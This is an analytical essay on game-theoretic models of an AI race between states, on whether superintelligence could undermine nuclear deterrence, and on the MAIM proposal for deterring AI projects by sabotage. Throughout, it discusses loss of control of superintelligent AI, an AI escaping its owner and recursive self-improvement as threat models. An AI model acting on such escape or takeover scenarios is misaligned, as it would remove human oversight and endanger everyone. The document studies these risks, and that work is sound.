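Restraint is harder to justify when there are more builders. Suppose a state faces five rivals, each with an independent 20 per cent chance of deploying. The chance that at least one deploys is 67 per cent, and the state should still wait. A sixth rival raises that chance to 74 per cent, which is high enough that the state should deploy. Tan correctly notes that the cancellation survives in a race with many players, but the number of players also affects whether a state can believe that its own restraint would matter.

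Tan comes close to accepting this when discussing verification. If reliable monitoring shows that the rival won't be able to deploy for a long time, Tan expects the leading state to ignore the preemption threshold and use the survival threshold instead, which amounts to setting *q* near zero. Tan doubts that the calm would last, because the trailing state might rush out an unsafe system once it sees that the leader is almost ready.

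Tan's model also leaves out any benefit from delay. Safety does improve with research time in the model, by the formula π = 1 − e^(−λτ), where τ is the time spent on research and λ is the rate of learning. But the model compares leader and follower at the same moment, as though the rival would deploy the moment the state held back. Suppose λ is 0.5 a year. The chance of disaster is then 37 per cent after two years of research and 14 per cent after four. If the state holds back at two years and its rival takes two more to deploy, the expected loss falls from 0.37*D* to 0.14*D*, so *D* no longer cancels, even though the rival is certain to deploy in the end.

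### Sharing the prize and trusting one's own system

Tan's main remedy, apart from making developers liable for unsafe deployment, is to share the prize. If the follower gets half, leading has no advantage and the preemption threshold becomes infinite. The suicide region closes before that, when the follower's share reaches

*S* = (1 − π)*D* / (*I* + 2(1 − π)*D*).

With the usual numbers, this is 40 per cent if the disaster would cause a loss of 100, and about 49 per cent if it would cause a loss of 1,000. At a share of 40 per cent, the preemption and survival thresholds are both 62.5. A planner who added up both states' gains and losses would deploy at the same point.

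Smaller shares help much less. Giving the follower 10 per cent raises the preemption threshold only from 12.5 to 15.6, and giving 25 per cent raises it to 25. A government would therefore have to promise its rival a nearly equal split, and the rival would have to believe the promise. Tan suggests a "windfall clause", an agreement to redistribute the profits of AGI after the race. But Tan's race is so intense because the winner can dominate everyone else, and a winner that powerful could refuse to pay.

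A state may also believe that its own system is safer than its rival's. The disaster then fails to cancel, but it pushes towards deployment. If the state's own chance of success is π₁ and it puts the rival's at π₂, and the winner takes everything, its advantage from leading is

π₁*V* − *I* + *D*(π₁ − π₂).

Tan calls the last term the "saviour premium". Suppose a disaster would mean a loss of 100, and the state believes its own system has an 80 per cent chance of working and its rival's has a 75 per cent chance. The preemption threshold then falls from 12.5 to 6.25. If the state puts the rival's chance at only 70 per cent, the threshold falls to zero, and the state would deploy a worthless system to keep the rival from deploying a dangerous one. If a disaster would mean a loss of 1,000, a difference of one percentage point is enough to lower the threshold to zero.

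Tan finds this reasoning in the public statements of Amodei, Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Each of them can believe his own system is the safest, but at most one can be right. By the same formula, a state that instead gave its rival's system an 85 per cent chance of working would wait until AGI was worth 18.75. Few if any governments seem to have argued for letting a rival go first on those grounds.

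The saviour premium depends on certainty that the rival will deploy. If the rival might wait, a state that deploys to save the world from the rival's system may create a danger that would not otherwise have existed.

### When restraint is stable

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND Corporation report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), reaches a more hopeful conclusion. In its model, two countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. The country that gets AGI first gains *A*, and the other gains a smaller amount *B*. If they choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both lose *c*.

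When both hold to the baseline, each can expect 0.5*A* + 0.5*B*. A country that accelerates alone can expect (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c*. Accelerating alone is therefore a mistake when

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) < *c*.

This is the exact condition for mutual restraint to be a Nash equilibrium, an outcome that neither player can improve on by changing only its own choice. The left side is the expected gain from being more likely to win, and the right side is the shared loss.

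Suppose being first is worth 100, being second is worth 20, and a country that holds back against an accelerating rival has a 20 per cent chance of winning. The left side is then 0.3 × 80 = 24. If the shared cost is 10, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma and both accelerate. If it is 40, one country's payoffs are as follows:

| | Rival holds back | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 60 | −4 |
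| Country accelerates | 44 | 20 |

This is a Stag Hunt, in which each country does best to match the other, whether by holding back or accelerating. The two payoffs in the right-hand column differ by 24 whatever the shared cost is, because an accelerating rival has already imposed that cost on both countries. Tan's cancellation therefore occurs in this model too. Abraham and colleagues and Tan agree about how a country should respond if its rival is certain to race, but they disagree about whether it should assume this.

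Tan describes the RAND model as an account of the choice before a race begins, and Tan's own model as an account of a race already under way. But governments and companies decide many times whether to train and deploy a more capable system, and having raced last year does not commit them to deploying next year. If the rival accelerates with probability *q* and the shared loss is *c*, the RAND payoffs favour acceleration when 24 is greater than (1 − *q*)*c*. With a loss of 40, this happens when the rival is more than 40 per cent likely to accelerate, and with a loss of 240, more than 90 per cent. As in the extension of Tan's model, the gain from racing has to exceed the shared loss multiplied by the chance that holding back would prevent it.

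Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly whether to accelerate until AGI arrives, earning ordinary returns from lesser advances along the way. Each can then threaten to accelerate permanently if the other ever does, a form of deterrence by punishment. If AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round, the threat can sustain restraint as long as the countries earn more in the meantime when both hold back than when both accelerate. The threat weakens as AGI gets closer, because its arrival ends the game, leaving no later round for punishment. It also works only if each country can detect the other's acceleration.

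In the RAND model, two accelerating countries are no more dangerous than one. A country facing an accelerating rival therefore never adds to the risk by accelerating too, so Chicken can't arise under any plausible assumptions. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if a second accelerator increased the risk. They also assume that both countries have the same view of the danger and the same stake in avoiding it. In practice, one government may think the risk negligible while the other is terrified of it, and restraint is an equilibrium only if the inequality holds for both.

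Another RAND paper, Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), lets states sabotage each other as well as race or wait. It begins with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, played once. Mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but in equilibrium each sabotages the other. Root finds that adding "wonder weapons" derived from AGI, preemptive strikes, or repeated play makes the rivalry worse. The effect of repeated play is surprising, because repetition is usually expected to help players escape a prisoner's dilemma, and in the model of Abraham and colleagues it can. Whether it helps evidently depends on what the players can do to each other between rounds. Root also finds that cumulative existential risks, such as misuse or loss of control, could create conditions for cooperation. In this model too, a shared catastrophe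 can favour restraint, but the risk has to outweigh incentives to sabotage as well as to race.

### Fifteen per cent and four worlds

Roussel and colleagues instead assume that the risk depends on how careful the winner was. In their model, a state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control, while a state that pauses and wins has none. A state that pauses may still beat one that races, so pausing reduces the danger even if the rival is certain to race.

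A safe victory is worth 1, a safe defeat is worth 1 − *W*, and a disaster is worth −*C*. Suppose that *W* = 1, so the loser gets nothing. Suppose also that the two states are equally capable and that there is little uncertainty about the technology (0.1 on the scale that Roussel and colleagues use). If both states race, the chance of disaster is 15 per cent. If one pauses, the chance of disaster falls to about 12 per cent, but that state's chance of winning drops from 50 to 18 per cent. A state would accept that trade only if it feared disaster a great deal.

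Roussel and colleagues sort the possible outcomes into four "worlds". Their formulas give the following ranges for *C*, measured in multiples of the value of a safe victory:

| World | What the states do | Cost of disaster in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Below 1.6, for equal rivals |
| Trust | Both pause if each expects the other to, and otherwise both race | From 1.6 to 8.9, for equal rivals |
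| Safe Harmony | Both pause, whatever each expects of the other | Above 8.9, for equal rivals |
| Subversion | The stronger state pauses and the weaker one races | From 1.0 to 3.7, if the stronger state would win 90 per cent of the time at equal pace |

In Subversion, the stronger state is so likely to win that it can be careful without losing its advantage. The weaker state has a 10 per cent chance of winning if both pause, but racing raises this to 33 per cent. A large lead may therefore make the leader more cautious and its rival more reckless.

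Restraint does not require a very high *C*. Total defeat counts as zero here, so *C* = 1.6 means that the gap between disaster and defeat is 1.6 times the gap between defeat and victory. Most people would probably put human extinction well above that. But a government that considers defeat by its rival as bad as extinction has a *C* of zero, and it will race even if it fully accepts the 15 per cent.

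Restraint also becomes easier when the winner's advantage is smaller or the technology is less certain. If *W* falls from 1 to 0.7, the boundaries for equal rivals drop from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 5.9. If the uncertainty doubles, they drop to 0.8 and 2.2, because a sprint then wins only 68 per cent of the time. Confidence that superintelligence is within reach is therefore dangerous in itself, because it makes cutting corners look more likely to succeed.

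Roussel and colleagues present their model as a case for a moratorium, but a state that "pauses" in it may still win, and its superintelligence is then perfectly safe. The choice is really between careful and careless development, since nobody would win under a true moratorium. They also take the 15 per cent figure from surveys about the overall danger of advanced AI, but attribute all of that danger to haste. If a careful project still had a 10 per cent chance of losing control, slowing down would remove only a third of the risk, and the case for pausing would be much weaker. Finally, the game ends when one side succeeds, though they concede that in reality the loser might go on to build its own superintelligence.

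They argue that governments already see loss of control as more harmful than they used to. Their evidence includes the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries expressed concern about catastrophic risks in November 2023, the new government institutes for AI safety, and an executive order by President Biden that required developers to share safety test results. This shows that governments are aware of the subject, but signing a declaration requires very little of them, and President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

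### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma?

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the usual assumption behind racing but argue that it is a reason not to race. People who want the United States to race assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. But a system able to defeat a great power's armed forces would also threaten its owner if it escaped. The advantage would probably be decisive only if the system improved extremely fast, which is also when Katzke and Futerman expect control to be hardest. Rivals might attack the project before it was finished. Even if the project succeeded, the few people in charge of the system could use it to overthrow their own democracy. Tan's model leaves out the connection between speed and danger, because the value of the prize and the chance of disaster can vary independently in it.

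Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a "trust dilemma", another name for the Stag Hunt. In their example, each state gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race, while a lone racer gets 2 and its rival gets 0. (Their printed table puts the column player's payoff first.) If these numbers are taken literally, a state does better by holding back unless its rival is at least 89 per cent likely to race. That fits their argument that even far from perfect methods of verifying an agreement could make cooperation possible.

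Another example in the same paper points the other way. In it, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk of losing control. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence, which will end in either loss of control or Chinese dominance. If American leaders regard loss of control and Chinese dominance as equally bad, they will build, because 10 per cent is the smaller risk, even though China is 80 per cent likely to hold back. So a trust dilemma can require a great deal of trust. Two states may prefer mutual restraint and still race on slight suspicion if they see little difference between defeat and catastrophe.

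Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race. They consider the case unrealistic and add that a state that races persuades its rival that it must race too. In 2025 they did not think a race to AGI had begun, because governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between the leading laboratories and between countries, and many developers released their models for anyone to download. They also cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found no support in Chinese rhetoric or investment for the view that China was pursuing such a race. In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues still judged that China did not appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

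Chinese officials have less reason to be reassured about the United States. In 2024, Congress's U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Private companies also make the estimate harder. All these models treat a country as a single player, but a government that wants to hold back may be unable or unwilling to restrain its own companies, so its rival has to consider what those companies might do too.

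Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out their argument as a series of payoff tables, starting with the prisoner's dilemma that advocates of racing have in mind and adjusting it in stages. The table below gives one state's payoffs at each stage. Only the order of the payoffs matters, since they warn against reading much into the particular numbers.

| Stage of the argument | Race alone | Both hold back | Both race | Hold back alone |
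|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Racing brings catastrophic risks | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| The winner may not dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation has benefits of its own | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

Adding catastrophic risk lowers each state's payoff from 2 to 1 when both race, but racing is still the better choice whatever the rival does. This is partly because Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave the lone racer's payoff at 4, as though racing alone carried no extra risk of disaster. If they had reduced that payoff below 3 as well, catastrophic risk alone would have turned the prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma. If they had also made a race between both states worse than holding back alone, which they acknowledge might be right if the danger is extinction, a state would have had reason to hold back even against a rival that was sure to race. In their tables, racing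 stops being the dominant choice only when they question whether the winner could dominate everyone else.

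## Would the winner of an AI race escape nuclear deterrence?

How much a state loses by coming second in an AI race depends on what the winner could do to it. The United States, Russia and China each expect to be able to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. A rival with superintelligence could dictate terms to them only if it took that ability away or found a form of pressure that nuclear weapons can't deter.

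Those who think the winner could escape deterrence usually argue that superintelligence would speed up military research, yielding ways to find submarines and mobile launchers, shoot down missiles, or disable the systems that carry launch orders. Rivals could then no longer retaliate and would have to do what the leader told them. Hendrycks and colleagues call this outcome a "strategic monopoly" on power. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks a lead of only months could be decisive. In passages collected in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he imagines robot factories producing thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. As Katzke and Futerman argue, the leap would have to be sudden, or rivals would keep up.

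### Faster research, slower hardware

There is good evidence that AI speeds up research. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, a paper from Los Alamos, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) estimate that at the pace of progress from 1994 to 2016, researchers would have needed until the 2070s to predict protein structures as accurately as the AI system AlphaFold did in 2020. AI also makes ideas much cheaper to generate and test. A team of mathematicians might spend a million dollars on one long-shot method of breaking codes, whereas AI agents could generate and test a thousand such methods for a few hundred dollars.

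That approach suits problems where answers are easy to check. For example, researchers can test a new factoring method by running it on a number. But the only way to check a plan for destroying every Russian nuclear weapon at once is to try it.

New weapons also take time to build. The US Navy began building its first Columbia-class submarine in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and even modest changes to warheads typically take a decade. Generous and colleagues worry that this slowness would leave American forces exposed to an adversary's discoveries. But an attacker would also have to build systems such as satellites, undersea sensors and interceptors, so the outcome depends heavily on which side has more to build and how fast each can build it.

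### What a disarming strike must achieve

Suppose a state has 20 launchers, and an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. On average, one launcher survives.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Chance that none of 20 survives | Chance that none of 100 survives |
|---|---|---|
| 95 per cent | 36 per cent | 0.6 per cent |
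| 99 per cent | 82 per cent | 37 per cent |
| 99.9 per cent | 98 per cent | 90 per cent |

A submarine counts as one launcher here, although it carries far more warheads than a truck does. Sam Winter-Levy, who wrote a 2025 *Foreign Affairs* essay on AI and nuclear deterrence with Nikita Lalwani, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that a submarine can carry up to 200 warheads. An attacker that missed just one submarine would therefore probably not achieve a meaningful victory.

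The table assumes that each attempt succeeds or fails separately, which may be wrong if a single AI system tracks all the launchers. Suppose there is a 95 per cent chance that the system works perfectly and the strike destroys all 20 launchers, and a 5 per cent chance that one trick defeats it everywhere and all 20 survive. A reckless leader might find those odds more tempting, even though the average number of surviving launchers is still one.

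Missile defence also lowers the standard the strike has to meet. If each surviving launcher fires one missile and the attacker's defences stop 80 per cent of them, each of the original 20 launchers has only a 1 per cent chance of hitting the attacker. The attacker's chance of escaping retaliation altogether rises from 36 to 82 per cent. If the target country doubles its launchers to 40, that chance drops to 67 per cent.

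*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that a large AI lead could make a disarming strike feasible by the mid-2030s. But the attacker would have to disable submarines, mobile launchers and silos almost simultaneously. It would also have to prevent the victim from launching on warning, that is, firing as soon as sensors detect incoming missiles.

### Submarines and mobile launchers

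Seawater blocks radar and most other electromagnetic signals, so navies mainly listen for submarines. Modern submarines are so quiet that they occasionally collide underwater. AI could help find them by combining many sensors' readings of faint traces, such as sounds, small disturbances in the Earth's magnetic field, and wakes that satellite radar detects on the surface.

The most recent technical assessment, Sanchez's *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (2026), examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI. Only using AI to analyse sound from passive sonar improved detection, and the improvement was gradual. Sanchez considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades.

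Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, expects new technology to protect nuclear-armed submarines more than it endangers them over the next 20 years. Russia and China keep theirs in "bastions", defended waters near their own coasts, where they can install and maintain sensors and underwater drones more easily than a distant attacker could. American submarines can hide in tens of millions of square kilometres of open ocean. The United States also has fewer nuclear-powered attack submarines for hunting its rivals' submarines, with 50 in the Atlantic and Pacific in 2022, down from 96 in 1985.

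Other experts disagree. ANU School of Cybernetics' *Will science and technology make the oceans transparent* (2020) describes an Australian study that found missile submarines were likely to lose their advantages within 30 years. David Stupples, an engineer at City St George's, University of London, believes that AI and sensor networks are already making the ocean transparent. Pimpale proposes using radar satellites to spot wakes and laser satellites to detect submarines within 200 metres of the surface, though the lasers need clear weather. Both types of satellite would reveal a submarine only temporarily, so underwater drones would have to follow it. Furgolle (2026) reports that the shift to fully autonomous underwater vehicles is still at an early stage.

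China is working on something similar. *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent* (Graham and Singer) describes a five-layer network of sensors, from the seabed to space, across the western Pacific. Horowitz (2026) sees China's undersea sensors and drones as a way to offset a long-standing American advantage. These systems could make the waters around Taiwan much more dangerous for American attack submarines. But American missile submarines don't have to go there, since they can fire at targets thousands of miles away.

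For technologies that we know about, Sanchez and Stefanick make the stronger case. Their forecasts are less reassuring if AI speeds up research. Rendall and colleagues cite a prediction that AI will probably bring a century of technological progress in a decade. At that rate, the 20 years of progress in Stefanick's forecast would take two. Faster research would do more to overcome the limits of today's equipment than those set by the noise and size of the ocean.

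Mobile launchers look more vulnerable. They hide under bridges, in tunnels and beneath netting, and they move in short bursts, often at night or under cloud. The United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can read, and AI is good at finding patterns in such data. An attacker could bombard the whole area where a launcher might be, so AI would help even without locating each launcher exactly, by shrinking that area until the attacker had enough warheads to cover it.

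Defenders can respond cheaply by covering more roads with netting, building decoys, making the trucks drive faster, or shooting down satellites in a crisis. AI could also help them deceive the searchers. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes RAND researcher Edward Geist's argument that AI may prove to be a "fog of war machine" that makes the battlefield harder to understand.

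### Interceptors and launch orders

A national missile defence would have less than half an hour to track perhaps hundreds of objects moving at 20 times the speed of sound, pick out the warheads from the decoys, and hit the warheads. Winter-Levy mentions an American plan that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

Pimpale argues that the obstacle to missile defence has always been cost rather than physics. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, the defence loses an arms race. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while the rival still paid $1 million for a missile, the defence would win.

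That example requires a hundredfold saving, but Pimpale elsewhere predicts a tenfold one, which would only make the two prices equal. Even a tenfold saving looks optimistic. At two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research and overheads account for roughly half to 70 per cent of spending, so eliminating them would make rockets two or three times cheaper. The rest of the saving would have to come from cheaper components and production. That is possible, since testing and design account for much of the price of specialised parts. However, decoys cost even less than missiles.

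Nuclear weapons can also be delivered without missiles. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to cross an ocean by itself. A desperate state might smuggle small bombs into its rival's cities in advance, much as Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack airfields.

An attacker might instead try to stop the launch order from getting through. Winter-Levy considers a cyberattack on command systems the most plausible way for AI to weaken deterrence, and also the hardest to assess. The American command network contains more than 150 systems, and some countries' command bunkers are 700 metres underground. An intruder could not test its malware on the real network without risking discovery, and the victim might take the intrusion for the start of a war. Even a successful attack might only delay retaliation, so the attacker would have to destroy the weapons before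 communications recovered. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander to retaliate if the government has been destroyed.

### Fearon's case and the problem of time

The political scientist James Fearon makes the fullest argument that nuclear deterrence would survive, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). He argues that a disarming strike involves thousands of uncertain steps that nobody can rehearse under real conditions, so even a superintelligence could not reliably estimate the strike's chance of success. He does not claim that every weapon would stay hidden.

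Defenders can take several steps to protect their nuclear forces without AI as good as the attacker's. They can make some of the information an attacker needs impossible to know in advance. If a commander chooses a route by tossing a coin in a closed room, no amount of intelligence can predict it the day before. Defenders can also disconnect command systems from other networks and encrypt messages with printed tables of random codes. If they keep the tables secret and use each code only once, no computer can break the cipher. If submarines became easy to find in the oceans, the United States could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, and Russia could put them in Lake Baikal.

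Fearon also relies on Geist's stronger claim that combining so much noisy data may be computationally intractable, no matter how good the computer is. Winter-Levy is rightly reluctant to go that far. Proofs of intractability usually concern exact answers to the hardest cases, and an attacker might need only good approximations.

Rendall and colleagues raise the more general doubt that people who speculate about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. This gives us equal reason to be uncertain whether deterrence would hold and whether the winner of the race would dominate. Fearon concedes that an AI capable of controlling minds would defeat his countermeasures, and adds that nuclear deterrence might not then be among our five biggest problems.

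His argument is weaker on timing, because countermeasures work only if the defender adopts them soon enough. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, the US Navy became better at tracking Soviet submarines than people generally realise. The submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, and the Soviets were slow to adapt. The United States never came close to being able to destroy the whole Soviet arsenal, but a technology that advances faster might give an attacker a larger lead before the defender adapts. A rival may notice thousands of new satellites or undersea sensors and respond, but it might miss a sudden, large improvement in the software an attacker uses to interpret intelligence it already has.

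Generous and colleagues therefore doubt that upgrading existing forces would be enough. They think it would be safer to prepare many different ways of retaliating, including weapons the United States has developed but never deployed, though they admit this could start a destabilising arms race.

Other countermeasures are even more dangerous. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, suggest that a frightened state might give more people the authority to launch, or automate retaliation. It might even threaten to cause a nuclear winter by detonating a stockpile on its own territory. That would be a cheaper version of Kahn's Doomsday Machine. Missile defence could not stop it, but the threat would deter only an attacker who believed a nuclear winter would follow.

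### How long would a lead last?

Time's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* notes that the American nuclear monopoly lasted about four years, and Soviet spies helped end it. An AI lead could be easier to steal, because a trained model is a set of files. Generous and colleagues observe that models anyone can download are not far behind the best commercial ones. Progress at the frontier may also slow. Hoover Institution (2026) lists possible limits on larger models, including a shortage of training data and a declining ability to learn new things. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, followers will tend to catch up.

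On the other hand, a short lead matters more when progress is fast. If AI makes technology advance ten times as quickly, a six-month lead is worth five years of progress at the old rate. That is a large lead, but five years is still less than half the time it takes to build a Columbia-class submarine. If advances in AI also speed up further AI research, the gap could keep widening unless the follower steals the leader's results.

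A thief who copies the model does not get the data centres needed to run it, or the factories, satellites and interceptors needed for a disarming strike. A lead in hardware should therefore last longer than a lead in software, but it also takes longer to build and is easier to see. To disarm a nuclear rival, the winner would have to keep its lead through design, production, deployment and training, while the rival neither copied the important parts nor protected its weapons.

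### Dominance without disarmament

A leader might launch a disarming strike without expecting to destroy every enemy weapon. Many academics think that destroying 90 per cent of an arsenal is pointless, because the remaining 10 per cent would still devastate the attacker. American policy has long held that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty, a view known as damage limitation. On that view, AI could make American nuclear threats more credible even if retaliation remained possible. Pimpale adds that very accurate weapons could have small warheads and cause little fallout, reducing the deaths from a disarming strike from millions to tens of thousands. That might weaken the moral inhibition against attacking, but the attacker would still risk losing some of its own cities.

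The United States did not use its early nuclear monopoly to impose its will on the Soviet Union. Winter-Levy attributes this partly to moral and political constraints, including leaders' belief that the public would not tolerate an unprovoked nuclear attack. The precedent is only mildly reassuring, because the United States had few bombs at the time.

The leading state could also dominate its rival without neutralizing the rival's nuclear arsenal. Goldstein and Salib point out that nuclear weapons protect only what a state would plausibly risk nuclear war to defend. American nuclear weapons, for example, did not prevent Russia from invading Ukraine. A state with far better AI could win one proxy war after another. If the United States lost the race, it might still be able to deter an invasion of its own territory but be unable to stop Chinese expansion in the South China Sea.

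Fearon accepts that AI could help a state seize territory that its rival considers marginal, but he thinks coercion over vital interests would fail. He compares conventional conflict to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins, and brinkmanship between nuclear powers to an auction in risk, in which the side that cares more can outbid a stronger opponent. The United States and South Korea have a combined economy about a thousand times the size of North Korea's, yet they have not been able to make it give up its nuclear weapons.

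North Korea is good evidence that a weak nuclear state can survive. But a great power reduced to North Korea's position, safe from invasion and with little influence beyond its borders, would still feel dominated.

### Fear of a disarming strike

*By 2040, artificial intelligence could upend nuclear stability* (2018), a summary of a RAND paper, identifies the main danger as AI's potential to encourage people to take apocalyptic risks. Fearon thinks a planned surprise attack is unlikely even if AI improves its prospects. He is more worried that a crisis would set off what Schelling called the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. Rendall and colleagues similarly argue that even baseless fears could make governments quick to fire.

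Governments can prepare for such a crisis in ways that make retaliation more certain but also make accidents more likely. Missile trucks that drive faster are more likely to crash. Submarines can communicate less to avoid having their signals intercepted, but they may then miss an order to stand down. If more officers have the authority to launch, one of them may mistake a false alarm for a real attack.

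If superintelligence could not disarm a nuclear power, a nuclear-armed state that lost the race would lose influence but keep its independence. The winner-takes-all payoffs in models of the race would then be too extreme. A threat to go to war over a rival's AI project would also be less credible, because the state making the threat could tolerate the project's success.

Uncertainty about whether a disarming strike would work affects the two sides differently. Suppose both governments think it has an even chance. The leader will probably hold back, because a failed strike would expose its cities to retaliation. The follower sees an even chance that its only protection is gone, and it can't be sure that the leader will stay cautious or that the odds won't get worse. It may become desperate and consider attacking the leader's AI project while the leader is still deterred.

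If a government wrongly believes that superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power, the effect depends on whether that government is leading or trailing in the AI race. A mistaken follower may put its forces on high alert or attack an AI project that never threatened its deterrent. A mistaken leader is more dangerous, because it may launch a strike that fails and suffer the retaliation it thought it had prevented. To correct the leader's mistake, the follower would have to show that its weapons can survive, but the most convincing evidence would reveal how it hides them.

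## Deterrence by sabotage: Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

A state that is losing an AI race would have less to fear if it could keep anyone from winning. In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a strategy based on this idea. They expect rivals to sabotage any state's bid for dominance through AI, and they think this prospect could deter states from trying. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a deliberate reference to mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Wang was then running Scale AI, a company that supplies training data.

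### Why a rival would interfere

The argument begins with a dilemma that the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* describes. If a state builds superintelligence and keeps control of it, the state may use it against rivals. If the state loses control, the superintelligence may harm every state, including the builder's allies. A promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure rivals much. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) points out that Russia would take little comfort from such a promise by the United States.

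A simple calculation, which is not in the proposal, shows how the two dangers combine. Suppose the builder will keep control with probability π, in which case its dominance does its rival a harm *H*. If the builder loses control, the rival suffers a loss *D*, as in Tan's model. Sabotage works with probability *s* and costs the saboteur *K*, including the risk of starting a war. The rival gains by sabotaging the project if

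*s*[π*H* + (1 − π)*D*] > *K*.

Suppose the builder has an 80 per cent chance of keeping control, and sabotage has a 50 per cent chance of working and a cost of 20.

| Harm from dominance (*H*) | Harm from loss of control (*D*) | Harm the rival expects | Harm that sabotage averts on average | Does the rival sabotage? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 60 | 30 | Yes |
| 10 | 100 | 28 | 14 | No |
| 10 | 1,000 | 208 | 104 | Yes |

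In Tan's race, the size of the disaster, *D*, cancelled out because a state that held back would suffer from its rival's mistake anyway. Sabotage lets a state prevent the mistake, so *D* matters again, provided the saboteur doesn't go on to build the same system itself. A state whose nuclear weapons would still protect it from the winner, as Fearon expects, has a low *H*, so it has little reason to interfere unless it is very afraid of an AI system escaping.

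Governments might not see the danger in time. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies and cyber commands need little persuading, since their job is already to spy on rivals and prepare to disrupt their technology. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless. But they think either might risk war, as the United States did over Cuba in 1962, if it could see that the other's AI systems were rapidly improving themselves.

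### Easy targets and a threshold

The next step in the argument is that rivals can sabotage a project. The most advanced AI projects need hardware worth billions of dollars, in data centres so large and hot that they are difficult to put underground. Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most laboratories as remarkably lax, and note that the best chips come through a fragile supply chain that powerful states could block for months or years. A builder could fix some of these weaknesses, but only by diverting time and money from the race.

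A leading state that understands all this should expect to lose its project, and so decide not to start it. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney restate this final step as a choice for the United States, which they assume is ahead. It could keep racing and risk Chinese attacks, or negotiate a slower pace for both countries. Hendrycks and colleagues expect it to negotiate.

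The proposal's main threshold for sabotage is an "intelligence recursion", meaning recursive self-improvement with no human researchers involved. In the Lawfare interview *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), Hendrycks imagined a company with about 200 researchers suddenly running 100,000 AI researchers at 100 times human speed. He doubted that superpowers would sabotage each other over an AI system with expert knowledge of viruses, because they have little use for biological weapons and share an interest in keeping them from terrorists.

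Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish fully automated AI research from today's research, in which AI only assists, but this distinction is becoming harder to draw. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of self-reinforcing progress are arguably already visible, given how much AI engineering now depends on coding agents. A laboratory could approach full automation by handing over one task after another, without taking any step that looks like a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can tolerate some vagueness. American generals have said they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and rivals seem reluctant to test how destructive it would have to be.

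### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible responses from mild to severe:

1. Espionage, to learn what a rival is building and how far it has got.
2. Covert sabotage, which makes a project fail or perform badly without revealing who was responsible.
3. Overt cyberattacks, which visibly disable a data centre or the systems it depends on.
4. Physical strikes on data centres.
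5. Wider hostilities, including threats against things that have nothing to do with AI.

Threats on the lower rungs are more credible because the saboteur has less to lose by carrying them out. In the interview, Hendrycks called physical strikes "pretty needless", since a state could shut down a data centre by cutting off its power. Hendrycks and Khoja also see each step as a message. A state that responds mildly at first shows that it is worried and may go further.

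Covert sabotage communicates a threat poorly, however, because a laboratory that blames a failed training run on a software fault will fix the fault and try again. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM doesn't depend on knowing who carried out an attack, and anonymous sabotage can indeed stop a project. But an attack won't discourage the builder unless it at least suspects sabotage, and the builder can't comply without knowing which activity provoked the attack.

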